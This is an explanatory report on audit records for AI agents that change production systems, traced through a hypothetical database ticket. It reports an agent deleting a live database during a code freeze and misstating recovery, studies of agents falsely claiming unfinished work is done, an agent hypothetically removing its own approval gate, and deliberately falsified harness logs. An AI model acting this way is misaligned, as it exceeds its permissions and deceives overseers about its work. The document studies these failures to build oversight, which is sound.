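The company should choose its health thresholds and the length of the observation window before the deployment and include both in the frozen proposal. Otherwise an engineer can stop watching when the graphs look good, or pick a threshold that the results happen to meet. For OPS-412, the company might require no refused connections, memory use of at most 85%, and errors on at most 0.5% of payments. If *m*ⱼ is a measurement, *θ*ⱼ its threshold, *t*₀ the start of the window and *w* its length, the service counts as healthy only if

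*m*ⱼ(*t*) ≤ *θ*ⱼ for every *j* and every *t* from *t*₀ to *t*₀ + *w*

Missing measurements should count as a failure, because a crashed monitor also reports no errors. The monitoring window needs to include the conditions that prompted the change. An hour on a quiet night with 90 open connections shows very little about how the machine will handle 400. The company could use that hour to catch early faults and schedule a second window for the next busy day. In the meantime, "healthy for one hour, at most 90 connections" is a more useful entry than "healthy".

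### Failed, partial and repeated attempts

If the pipeline gets no reply to a request, the request may never have arrived, or the provider may have either refused it or carried it out, with the reply lost on the way back. The correct entry is "unknown" until someone reads the limit back. "Failed" would be a guess, and an engineer who trusts it may make the change a second time.

Repeating a request is harmless if the request is idempotent, meaning that carrying it out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. "Set the limit to 400" is idempotent, but retrying "Add 200 connections" could take the limit to 600 instead of 400.

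An idempotency key makes such retries safe. The pipeline attaches a unique value to the request and reuses it for every retry. The provider stores the key with the first result and, if the key arrives again, returns that result without repeating the change. The provider should also store a hash of the arguments that determine the effect, and reject a reused key if those arguments have changed. Without that check, a request for 4,000 could receive the stored "success" for 400. Not every provider supports these keys, and those that do may delete them after a while, so a late retry can still repeat the change.

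The record should list each attempt separately, with the time, the response and the key shared by all attempts at the same change. Without the key, an auditor might mistake three attempts at one change for three changes. The key also helps the executor enforce a single-use approval, because it can count keys instead of attempts.

The record of a batch change needs a result for every target. If nine of 12 databases accept a new limit, two reject it and one doesn't respond, "completed with errors" won't help the engineer who has to finish or reverse the work. A completed entry also doesn't always mean that the whole system reached its intended state. *AgentSWE* makes this point about its own effect logs, which record the actions an agent carried out.

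### What a rollback record needs

A rollback returns a system to an earlier state. It is itself a change to production, so its record needs the same five kinds of outcome evidence. For OPS-412, it also means another restart, which will cut off every program that is connected at the time. A useful record contains:

- the person or threshold that triggered the rollback, with the measurement that prompted it;
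- the approval, which the company can include in the original grant so that nobody has to wait for it during an outage;
- the exact state to restore, here a limit of 200 and settings version 58;
- a read-back showing 200, and health measurements afterwards;
- any effects that the rollback couldn't reverse, such as payments that failed in the meantime;
- the latest test of the procedure, with its date, environment, result and duration.

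Without a test, a company may discover during an outage that its rollback doesn't work. In its guidance on changes to agents, AWS recommends defining and testing a rollback for every type of change, repeating the tests quarterly and documenting the results. It also recommends that, by default, a rollback start automatically when measurements after a deployment breach their thresholds. The record of each test should also describe the conditions, since restoring a small staging database in two minutes is weak evidence of how long production would take.

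Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, add that simply attempting the same task again doesn't count as recovery. They also want companies to describe an undo by its consequences, because reverting a local file doesn't retract a release that people have already downloaded. The paper examines 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers, and finds that only two clearly describe recovery.

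### The Replit database deletion

A July 2025 incident shows why a tested rollback is better evidence than an agent's opinion about whether a rollback would work. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs programs. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change production. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

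The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit had "assured" him its rollback didn't support databases and that it had destroyed all database versions. He added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

Replit's documentation was more reliable than the agent. According to The Stack, it described a rollback as discarding later changes, including "any database changes". The same passage referred to the "development environment", so a reader might have wondered whether rollback covered production data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted data from production. Fortune reports that Replit's new safeguards included automatic separation of the development and production databases and improvements to rollback.

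California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Masad also said the company had backups. But it also describes Lemkin as having "no ability to roll back the changes", which repeats the agent's mistaken claim as fact.

The agent was too pessimistic about recovery, and such errors can also do harm. A customer who believed the agent might have abandoned recoverable data or overwritten it while rebuilding. A record of a recent successful restore would have given Lemkin a reason to try the rollback at once.

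### How often agents report unfinished work as done

Coding agents sometimes falsely report success. Yang and colleagues annotated 435 reports that coding agents wrote about their work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). That figure includes smaller errors, such as a wrong count of files. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. All the sessions came from public repositories whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so rates inside companies may differ.

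Many of these reports accompany real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a different repository from the one the pull request used, and reported "Done". *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes an agent that reported that 10 out of 10 tasks were complete and the feature worked. The user tried it and immediately got an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

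*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' claims with the actual state of simulated systems. In customer-service tasks, agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs. Most runs succeeded, and about 6% of all 9,876 runs, which also cover telecom tasks, ended in a false claim of success. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents claimed success in 76% of failed runs, but that figure comes from older models and counts only runs in which the agent reported a status.

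In the telecom tasks, agents claimed success in only 3% of failed runs. The simulated customer can check the result independently, which may discourage or expose false claims. These tasks also differ from the others in other ways, and Advani calls for testing more settings with independent checks before concluding that the checks cause the low rate.

An agent's admission of failure may deserve more trust than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* examined reports from agents that were building or optimising other agents. Nine reports made unsupported claims, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. In a separate editing task, 33 runs delivered an agent, and in 13 of them that agent's claims contradicted the logs, state or output at least once. Bad news also needs checking, as the Replit agent's mistake about rollback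 shows.

Another model can check the agent's record, but results vary widely. Advani tested five models as judges on the customer-service runs and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification, because the judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion. Yang and colleagues did better with a detector that uses a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, to compare each claim with the log. The detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught only 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

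Neither approach can recover what the log omits. If the log entry is "request accepted", a detector can reject the claim that the limit is now 400, but it can't determine the actual limit. A correct verdict can also rest on wrong facts. In one experiment in Gao's *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026), all 122 verdicts that agents delivered were correct, but 16 responses misreported the facts and 11 others exceeded the agent's authority.

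### Receipts that tie a claim to its evidence

A report would be easier to check if each claim pointed to its evidence. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, propose a receipt that links a claim in an agent's answer to the exact passage it relies on, the log of the run that produced it, and the version of the source the agent saw. In simplified form, the receipt contains the hash

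*D* = *H*(*E*, *c*, *ρ*, *R*, *m*)

where *E* is the ordered log up to the answer, *c* the claim, *ρ* its position in the answer, *R* the cited passages, and *m* the identity of the run and its sources. If someone moves a genuine citation to a different claim, or attaches a receipt from another run, the recomputed hash won't match.

The check caught 1,275 of 1,280 deliberate substitutions of this kind. Keeping a citation and a log side by side, even with the same run number on both, caught only 23% of attempts to attach a receipt to a different claim, compared with 99% for the full design.

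A claim can have a valid receipt and still be false. Hu and colleagues had people judge 384 pairs of claims and cited passages. A check of the receipt alone accepted 94% of the unsupported claims. Adding a filter cut this to 7%, but the filter also rejected about 15% of the supported claims. It requires every number, name and date in the claim to appear in the passage, and rejects certain contradictory words. For OPS-412, even the filter could accept "connection limit is 400" based on a provider's reply that reads "connection limit 400, pending restart", because the number matches and "pending" isn't one of the filter's contradictory words.

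The experiments only partly resemble deployment. They include tool tasks with errors and conflicting sources, and a receipt that identifies the source's version would be useful in production. In the "deployed and healthy" case, it would have led a reader straight to a health result for the older commit. But the main test of the format uses 128 records from HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, with an article's title as the claim. The agent only reads those sources. Hu and colleagues can also rerun an agent to see whether it produces the same log, while the payments company can't safely repeat a production change to check its record.

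The design also relies on the harness to record accurately, so a receipt can't expose a false entry any more than a hash chain can. Receipts signed by the receiving service would reduce this reliance.

### What "verified" should mean

An entry that reads "verified" could mean that the database returned 400 to an independent monitor, or that the agent reread its own message. Shi and DiFranzo argue that whoever uses the word should always identify the validator, its evidence, how it is separate from the actor, and what happens if the check fails.

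Their reasoning is that a validator can share the actor's blind spots. A second model given the same incomplete log has little independence, and the same is true of a person who reads only the agent's summary. A simple script that queries the database could be more independent than either because it uses different evidence. The poor results of Advani's judge models support this argument, since those models read records that the agents had largely produced.

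Of the 63 documents Shi and DiFranzo studied, four clearly described the validator's independence and 37 clearly described logs or other monitoring. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail and relied mainly on one person to classify them. Companies may also have controls they don't publish, so the counts describe public documentation, not actual practice.

Full independence is sometimes impossible or too expensive. Shi and DiFranzo accept automated checks for low-stakes, reversible actions, and ask organisations to disclose any assumptions the actor and validator share. For OPS-412, an adequate entry could read: "At 14:25, `db-monitor` queried `db-7c19e2` through its own read-only login and received 400. The monitor shares the company network with the pipeline but uses neither the pipeline's credential nor its log. Any other result would have stopped the deployment and alerted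 the on-call engineer."

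## What is lost when many agents share one pipeline?

A monitor with its own login can show that the production database accepts 400 connections, but not whose change raised the limit. To find out, a reader has to trace the change from the cloud provider's log back to the ticket, and each system along the way identifies it differently.

### What each hand-off keeps

This table follows OPS-412 through GitHub and AWS, because both companies document what they log.

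| Hand-off | What survives | What disappears or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent session to commit | The agent's account, if it has one | The session and the person behind the task, unless the harness adds them |
| Commit to merge | The pull request | The commit hash, if the host combines several commits into one |
| Merge to pipeline run | The hash of the merged commit | The author, because GitHub attributes the run to whoever pushed |
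| Pipeline run to deployment role | The repository and environment | The run number, unless the provider's log keeps it |
| Deployment role to the target's log | The role | The repository, the run and everyone behind them |

The audit trail starts with a clear author if the agent has its own account. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that Copilot's coding agent appears as the author of each commit it makes, and the person who gave it the task appears as co-author. The commit message links to the agent's session log. GitHub also signs these commits, which makes the author's name more reliable than the name Git accepts by default.

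According to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, many developers let coding agents act with the developer's full permissions. If such an agent commits under the developer's account, later systems don't have the information to add the agent's name.

The account attached to a pipeline run may not identify who wrote or pushed the change. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* notes that the "pushed by" field shows the account that pushed a commit, which may not be the author's. If a program pushes with a deploy key, which belongs to a repository, not a person, the field shows the administrator who verified the key. An administrator who verified a key two years ago could therefore appear to have pushed today's change.

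To reach the cloud, the pipeline job presents a signed token from GitHub, and AWS returns temporary credentials for a role such as `deploy-prod`. According to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*, when a job uses a protected environment, the token's default subject contains only the repository and the environment, so it is identical for every agent whose changes go through them. Other claims in the token hold the run number and the account that started the run. In November 2025, GitHub added a claim that identifies the exact job, because companies had no way to trace a token to a specific job (GitHub, 2025).

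The last hand-off loses the most identifying information. AWS's log service, CloudTrail, records the token's identity when the pipeline obtains the role. For the role's later calls, including the one that changes the limit, AWS describes the logged identity as "Role identity only (no user)". A reader can trace a later call back to the token's identity by matching the temporary key's identifier in the two log entries. That identifies a repository and an environment, which dozens of runs may share.

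AWS can add more information to the later entries through a session name or a source identity. The pipeline chooses the session name, which appears beside the role in each entry. The source identity appears in every request during the session, persists if the role takes on another role, and can't change, according to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*. For this kind of login, AWS takes the source identity from the token, but GitHub's documented claims don't include one. The session name is easier to use, but because the job supplies it, it is only as reliable as that job.

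### Five merges in one rollout

Suppose OPS-412 merges on a busy afternoon, while the pipeline is finishing an earlier rollout. By 14:20, five merges are waiting.

| Merge | Time | Author | Person behind it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 | `config-agent` | `engineer-27` (OPS-412) | Connection limit from 200 to 400 |
| 2 | 14:06 | `config-agent` | `engineer-31` | Memory per connection from 20 to 40 MB |
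| 3 | 14:09 | `update-agent` | None, it runs on a schedule | New version of a software library |
| 4 | 14:11 | `checkout-agent` | `engineer-27` | Retry failed payments |
| 5 | 14:15 | `engineer-19` | Herself | Corrected wording on receipts |

The pipeline deploys all five in run 8841. The company has had the foresight to put the run number in the session name, so the provider's log contains:

```
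14:26  deploy-prod/run-8841  prod-db   limit 200 -> 400                   success
14:26  deploy-prod/run-8841  prod-db   memory/connection 20 -> 40 MB      success
14:27  deploy-prod/run-8841  checkout  version 311 -> 312                 success
```

The database restarts, runs out of memory as traffic builds, and starts rejecting payments. At 14:41 the pipeline rolls back all five changes, again acting as `deploy-prod`.

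A reader can use the logs to reconstruct what the run contained. Comparing the run's commit with the previously deployed one gives the five merges, and the repository host records the author and reviewer of each. The first two entries in the provider's log match merges 1 and 2, because no other merge changed those values. The third entry covers merges 3, 4 and 5 together, because the pipeline built them into one new version of the checkout program. The provider's log therefore doesn't show what each of those three contributed.

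GitHub would attribute the run to `engineer-19` because she merged last. A dashboard that shows only the run and its account would identify her, even though she was the only person who had nothing to do with the database.

None of the logs shows which change caused the failure, and neither merge caused it alone. Under the old settings, connections could use at most 200 × 20 MB, or 4 GB. Either merge 1 or merge 2 alone would have raised this to 8 GB, within the 12 GB available on the machine, but together they raised it to 16 GB.

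Testing each merge separately would therefore find no fault. The team might have to test all ten pairs, and there are 31 possible combinations of one or more merges. Git can search the history for the first faulty commit, but the search would stop at merge 2, where the two settings first occur together. The team might then blame `engineer-31` and never look at OPS-412.

### An approval for the run

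Suppose a release manager approved run 8841 through a protected environment. The record shows that they agreed to deploy one commit, but nobody reviewed the two database settings together.

A run can also pick up more changes after it is approved. If the manager approves at 14:12 and the job fetches the newest version of the code when it starts at 14:20, the run will include merge 5. Dismissing stale approvals doesn't prevent this, because that setting applies when a pull request changes after its review. Here no pull request changed, and each merge had its own valid review.

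The approval should therefore identify both the new commit, *c*, and the commit already running, *b*. The same new commit can bring different changes to production depending on where production starts. If someone rolls production back after the approval, deploying *c* will reapply whatever the rollback removed. With *b*′ as the running commit and *c*′ as the one about to be deployed, the executor goes ahead only if

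*b*′ = *b* ∧ *c*′ = *c*

This costs some delay, because any rollout or rollback that finishes in the meantime forces the manager to approve again.

The manager still has to judge how the changes interact, which is easier if the company rolls out high-risk changes separately. If OPS-412 had gone out alone, it would have worked, and the later rollout of merge 2 would have failed with only one new change to investigate. But separate rollouts take longer. If a rollout takes 20 minutes and the company watches the result for an hour, five separate rollouts take 400 minutes, compared with 80 for one combined rollout. A sensible compromise is to deploy changes to databases, permissions and stored data separately, and to batch low-risk changes such as receipt wording.

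### One account for everyone

A company can give each deployment task its own workload identity, such as `deploy-ops-412`, with permission to change settings only on the production database. The provider's log then links each change to its ticket, and a fault in one task can't reach systems that belong to another. The company has to automate issuing and removing these identities, and maintain the rules for what each may do. At hundreds of changes a day, mistakes in those rules could themselves cause outages. The pipeline must also apply each change separately, because a single run with one identity and five merges would still produce the log above.

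Kasselman and colleagues want an agent's identifier to stay the same for as long as the identity exists, so a company following their model can keep `config-agent` as the identifier and put the task in a short-lived credential.

Transaction tokens, which are short-lived and each cover one transaction, carry more of the history as they pass from program to program. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes a version for agents. The `sub` and `act` claims identify the person and the agent that obtained the original access token, and they can't change during the transaction. Another claim, `agentic_ctx`, identifies the current and originating agents and counts the hops between agents. Whenever one agent hands over to another, a token service issues a replacement token with this claim updated.

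Raut's tokens would work well for a direct call from an agent to a deployment tool, but they are a poor fit for a pull request. They follow a chain of synchronous calls, in which each program waits for the next to answer, while OPS-412 may wait hours for a reviewer. By then the token has expired, and nobody should store a token in a repository anyway. After the merge, the pipeline would need a new token that identifies `engineer-27` and `config-agent`, and the company would have to decide what evidence the token service accepts, such as the merged commit and its recorded approval.

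Relying on the token service also adds risk and work. Each trust domain, a group of systems under one security policy, must have exactly one logical token service, so deployments may stop if it fails. Every program in the chain has to check the tokens and pass them on, and Raut also recommends a registry of agents. The May 2026 draft is one person's submission to the IETF, which has not endorsed it.

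### When an agent can edit the pipeline

A pipeline is usually defined in a file, often in the same repository as the code it deploys. An agent with permission to edit the repository may therefore be able to edit the steps that hold its own changes for approval. It could do this without intending harm, for example if it were asked to speed up slow deployments and reasonably concluded that the problem was a step that waits 40 minutes for a person.

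A removed gate is hard to spot in the resulting record because it produces no entry. Every step in the run succeeded, so only someone who knows what the pipeline used to contain will notice that a step is missing. The token's claims include the hash of the workflow file, so a reader can retrieve the exact definition that ran, provided someone saved the claim.

To prevent this, the company has to move the deployment steps to a reusable workflow in a repository that agents can't change. The cloud provider then grants the role only to jobs that use that workflow. GitHub supports this through a claim called `job_workflow_ref`, which contains the workflow's path. A company can add this claim to the token's subject, but customising the subject replaces its default format, so a company that adds only the path would remove the environment from the subject. GitHub's example for this case includes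 the repository, the environment and the workflow.

The team that owns the protected workflow takes on more work, because every other team has to ask it for changes, even harmless ones. An error in the shared file also affects every deployment. The switch can interrupt deployments too. GitHub advises companies to set up the provider's new condition first, because the provider may otherwise reject the new tokens.

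### Retries and scheduled runs

When someone repeats a failed run, the repeat uses the permissions of the account behind the original run, and GitHub records the person who repeated it in a separate field, `triggering_actor` (*Differentiating triggering actor from executing actor*, 2022). The documented claims in the token for the cloud provider include the attempt number and the original actor but not `triggering_actor`, so the provider can tell that a request came from a second attempt but not who asked for it.

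GitHub names an initiator for a scheduled run even when nobody started it. This can be the person who last changed the repository's default branch, or the person who reactivated the schedule by editing it. Removing that person from the organisation doesn't stop the runs or change the name on them, as long as their account stays active. Someone investigating merge 3 could therefore end up questioning a person who left the team last year.

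The record is more accurate if it names the schedule as the initiator and refers to the schedule's approval and current owner. Similarly, in Raut's design, the token for an agent acting on its own usually identifies only the agent and no person. A company that records schedules this way has to keep its list of owners up to date. It also seems wise to make standing approvals expire, though some useful jobs will then stop because nobody renewed their approvals.

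### Sub-agents and the audit context

Suppose `config-agent` asks a second agent how many connections the database can handle, and that agent recommends 400. The commit shows only `config-agent`. Surapani and colleagues warn that a sub-agent (an agent that another agent calls) may have its own hidden instructions, memory and credentials. Kasselman and colleagues point out that an agent may also sit behind a tool's interface, in which case the first agent's log contains a tool call and no sign of a second model.

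*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to link such records. The user's interface, the agent and the service each write their own records, which all contain a shared audit context with three fields. `trace_id` identifies the whole task, `parent_id` points to the event that led to the recorded one, and `delegation_chain` lists the parties from the user onwards. Programs pass the context in a web request's headers or inside an access token.

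The draft defines four types of record:

- An **interaction record** covers what the user and agent exchanged, including approvals and refusals.
- An **action record** covers a call to a tool or service, at the point where it took effect.
- A **delegation record** covers authority that one party gives another.
- An **authorization transition record** covers a change in permissions, such as a new approval or an expiry. Read in order, these records show what an agent was allowed to do at any moment.

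Adapted to the sub-agent in OPS-412, a delegation record might contain:

```
"event_id":  "del-789",
"trace_id":  "trace-ops-412",
"parent_id": "act-456",
"delegator": "config-agent",
"delegatee": "sizing-agent",
"scope":     ["database-metrics:read"],
"expires_at": "14:30"
```

A reader can now see that the sub-agent existed, which agent called it, and that it was allowed to read measurements but not change the limit.

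This proposal has the most trouble with the shared pipeline. The context travels with requests, and a merge interrupts them, so the pipeline would have to recover the `trace_id` from the commit message or the pull request. The draft's example records also have room for only one parent each, while run 8841 has five. The pipeline could write separate action records for the two database settings, but the new version of the checkout program is a single action with three parents. Surapani and colleagues note that delegation in multi-agent systems can branch and merge, so a company would need to let `parent_id` hold a list.

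The example action record also omits the new value and the result, although Kuehlewind and Birkholz expect services to record outcomes. They describe the field names as placeholders, so they could easily add the missing fields. Their proposal can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if one operator controls every role and falsifies all the records.

Carrying one identifier through every system also reduces privacy. Any service that receives it can link the activities of an agent, and of the person behind it. Outside companies can learn who took part in a task and roughly how large it was. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with an opaque identifier at the company's boundary and keeping the key to it inside. The company must protect that key for as long as anyone might need the record. Their draft, also an individual submission, expires on 19 November 2026.

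### What SLSA and in-toto attest

Provenance attestations address the problem by recording claims about the software. The in-toto framework expresses these claims as signed statements. Each statement has a subject, identified by a hash, and a predicate, which contains the claim, such as "this platform built the file from that commit" or "these tests passed".

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of assurance and suggests formats for such statements. Its build provenance describes how a platform built an artifact and from what source. In the five-merge rollout, this provenance could connect version 312 of the checkout program to the commit that contains merges 3, 4 and 5. It would add little for merges 1 and 2, because changing a database setting may not involve a build.

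SLSA (2025) extended the framework with a source track, which covers how people write, review and manage code. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system |
| 2 | Preserve its history and issue source provenance for each new revision |
| 3 | Enforce the organisation's own technical controls continuously |
| 4 | Have two trusted persons agree to every change to a protected branch |

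Source provenance records when a change happened, who made it and which controls the host enforced. The host must create this record when the branch changes, which makes it much better evidence than a later reconstruction. At Level 3, if someone switches off a control and a change enters the branch, the company has to restart its claim of continuous enforcement from a later revision. That would expose some missing gates, but only those the company had listed among its controls.

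Level 4 fits agents awkwardly because SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. `config-agent` doesn't qualify, so OPS-412 would need two human reviewers instead of one, and an approval from Copilot wouldn't count. SLSA does let a company permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from two-party review. Its examples are bots that copy code between repositories and Dependabot, which updates software libraries. The exemption requires that no one can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code. Even if a coding agent's code is well protected, anyone who can write a ticket can influence its behaviour, so the exemption seems a bad fit for `config-agent`, though the wording could be read to allow it.

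These attestations also contain little information about approvals. SLSA leaves the format of source provenance to each repository host, so one host might record the reviewers' names while another records only that a review took place. SLSA's source track ends at the protected branch and sets no requirements for approving deployments. Neither track requires a field for the agent's session, the person it acted for or the production system it reached.

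A company can add these details because in-toto accepts new kinds of predicate. TODO Group (2026), an open-source industry association, describes OpenFab, a system that turns a request into code, runs checks and signs an attestation if they pass. OpenFab combines in-toto and SLSA with a gate that requires approval from a set number of people, such as two out of five, and records their approvals as evidence. To benefit, a company has to manage signing keys, store the attestations and make its executor refuse anything without one. Attestations that aren't checked before deployment help only with later investigations.

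### Logs that expire at different times

Every link in this chain depends on a log that somebody still has. If the logs needed to connect a change to its approval last *T*₁ to *T*ₙ days, the whole connection lasts only

*T* = min(*T*₁, …, *T*ₙ)

Suppose the payments company keeps its harness logs for 30 days, its pipeline logs for 90 and its provider logs for a year. After four months, an auditor can still find `deploy-prod/run-8841` in the provider's log, but the pipeline's log of that run has been deleted. GitHub describes the link from a Copilot commit to its session log as permanent, but the link is useful only while the log exists. AWS shows only recent events unless the customer has set up continuous delivery to storage, so without that setup the provider's entry may disappear first.

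Keeping every log for as long as the longest-lived one would solve this, but harness logs are large and can contain customer data or passwords. A remedy that takes less storage is to copy only the details that connect the systems' records, and to save them in one store as soon as the rollout ends. For each merge, these are the session identifier, the commit hash, the approval, the run number, the role session and the provider's entry. The full session log can then expire after 30 days, but after that no one can use it to find out why the agent chose 400.

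## Can a record be trusted if the agent's own software wrote it?

The harness, which runs the agent's tools, also writes the only full account of the run, so a reader who doubts that account has nothing to compare it with. Keeping the log for longer wouldn't make it more reliable. Dai and colleagues call such a record hearsay, after the courtroom rule that a party's statement about its own conduct doesn't prove what it did. They measure how far such records can mislead and what it takes to check them.

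### Records that only the harness writes

Dai and colleagues had a language model search the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. It found none. Thirteen frameworks kept no such record, and the other three kept a log that only the framework writes. A model from another vendor reached the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks. No human checked this particular result, and the search excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

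A framework could easily add a hash chain to its log. To see whether that would help, the researchers added one to aider, a coding tool, and made aider falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it recorded the model as claiming that every test had passed, though the model had made no such claim. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because it only detects changes to entries that have already been written.

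Harnesses also lose record entries without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If a model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. SWE-agent had rejected nearly all of the missing calls, so these gaps mostly hide attempted actions rather than completed ones. For OPS-412, such a gap could hide a first attempt to set the limit to 4,000.

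Of the 365 unaltered records in the study, 33 would have misled a reader. Nearly all of those came from SWE-agent, and the problem was much rarer elsewhere. But nothing in the 33 records distinguished them from the others.

### What a careful reader can tell

The main experiment tested whether a reader could make up for this. Five harnesses each attempted fourteen short programming tasks. Eight tasks used small repositories and synthetic data to recreate failures from production incidents, and six came from a public set of real software bugs. Three language models and a panel of people then read the records, along with two items that the harness hadn't written: the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code at the end.

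With the records, the models identified the original fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. However, each model overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of its evidence came from something other than the agent's own words.

To test whether readers notice tampering, the researchers removed, rewrote or added one entry in each of 115 records. Readers saw either the altered copy or the original, but not both.

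| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Unaltered records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, by majority vote | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did best overall but missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught more, but it also flagged two in five of the honest records, which would leave an auditor with many false leads. The researchers had revised their alterations until a strong model couldn't reliably pick the altered copy from a pair, so cruder edits would probably be easier to spot.

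Missing replies were harder still to detect. The researchers asked two of the models directly whether each aider record was faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 doubted 7 of the 14 records that lacked a reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted more of the faithful records (11 of 14) than of those that lacked a reply (8 of 14).

### A ledger outside the harness

The study's remedy is to have a party outside the agent and its harness keep a separate record of the same actions. Any harness has to call a model and act on its surroundings, so the researchers put a logging program at both points. One part recorded every message between the harness and the model, and the other recorded every program that started and every file that changed.

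A script then compared this ledger with the harness's record. If *L* is the set of entries in the ledger and *R* the set in the record, the script looks for

omitted = *L* \ *R* and unsupported = *R* \ *L*

where \ means "in the first set but not in the second". An invented or rewritten entry appears in the unsupported set. The script also needs a short list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes without sending it to the model.

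The comparison detected all 28 of aider's false records. In November 2026, two months after first publishing the study, the researchers added a stricter test. They fixed every rule and exemption in advance, then ran three of the harnesses 84 times with GPT-5.5. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, but correctly flagged 15 of them for real gaps left by SWE-agent.

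A company setting this up might see more false alarms at first. In an earlier test on 115 other records, 37 honest records were flagged despite the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand. After they extended the list of exemptions, only one was still flagged. The rules also need testing against someone who knows them. When a model was given the rules and tried to add false entries, all 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence succeeded. In the next round, a one-line fix stopped every attempt that reused a genuine sentence.

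The models reading the record couldn't do what the script did. Giving them the ledger as well barely changed how often they identified the fault, and most of what they cited from the ledger was still the agent's own words. A company should therefore compare the two accounts mechanically before asking anyone to interpret them.

The tests covered runs of at most seven minutes in one research group's sandbox, and none deployed anything. For OPS-412, a ledger like this would cover the edit, the commit and the pull request, where the agent's run ends. The merge, the pipeline and the database need their own second writers.

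### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao starts with the claim a company wants to make about its agents and asks what would settle it. A claim is auditable only if it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agents are safe" specifies none of the four, so it can't be audited, whatever the logs contain.

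The payments company could make an auditable claim such as "every change that agents made to production database settings in October fell within a grant that a person had approved for those exact values". An auditor can then reach one of three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one change broke the policy. If the evidence is a missing grant, the log of grants has to be complete for the relevant period.
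- **Supported:** the records show that nothing in scope went unrecorded, and every change met the policy.
- **Undecidable:** anything else. The auditor names the record that would have settled the question.

One of Zhao's constructed emails shows why the last verdict matters. The agent's log contains no grant for it, and the authorization server lost its log for that hour when a team moved its storage. A person may have approved the email, so an auditor who reported a violation could be wrong. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failing.

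Auditors have long used similar tests, but Zhao argues that agents make three conditions harder to meet. *Coverage* requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, because an agent's actions may leave no trace outside its own log. *Authorization* requires independent evidence that a person approved the arguments that matter, such as the limit of 400. A bound approval supplies that evidence. *Completeness beyond integrity* requires a company to show separately that nobody altered the log and that nothing is missing from it.

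### Why the agent's log can't support the claim

Zhao proves that support is impossible without these conditions. The proof compares two possible histories that leave the same log. Applied to the payments company, it goes like this:

1. In World 1, `config-agent` makes two changes in October, and a person approved both. The claim is true.
2. In World 2, it makes the same two changes and a third that nobody approved. The harness leaves the third out of its log, so the claim is false.
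3. The harness log is identical in both worlds. So are its signatures, its hash chain and any checkpoint that another party holds, since they cover only the two entries that the harness wrote.
4. An auditor who reads only this log must reach the same verdict in both worlds.
5. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2, and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1. The only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable".

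If *V* is the auditor's rule and *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the logs from the two worlds, then *L*₁ = *L*₂ implies *V*(*L*₁) = *V*(*L*₂). A better signature or a cleverer rule can't change this.

The cloud provider's log can distinguish World 1 from World 2, because it has two entries in World 1 and three in World 2. If the provider's log also shows that the agent made the third change, and a complete log of grants contains no grant for that change, the verdict in World 2 is "contradicted".

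The same reasoning applies to approvals. If the only evidence of an approval is a line in the harness log, a reader can't tell whether a person approved the limit of 400, because the harness could have written the same line if nobody had.

A claim is much easier to contradict than to support, because a single unapproved change contradicts it, while supporting it requires records that would have revealed any such change. Even if the three conditions are met, the claim may still be unsupported, for instance if the agent could reach the database by an unlogged route. Zhao hasn't tested the method on real records.

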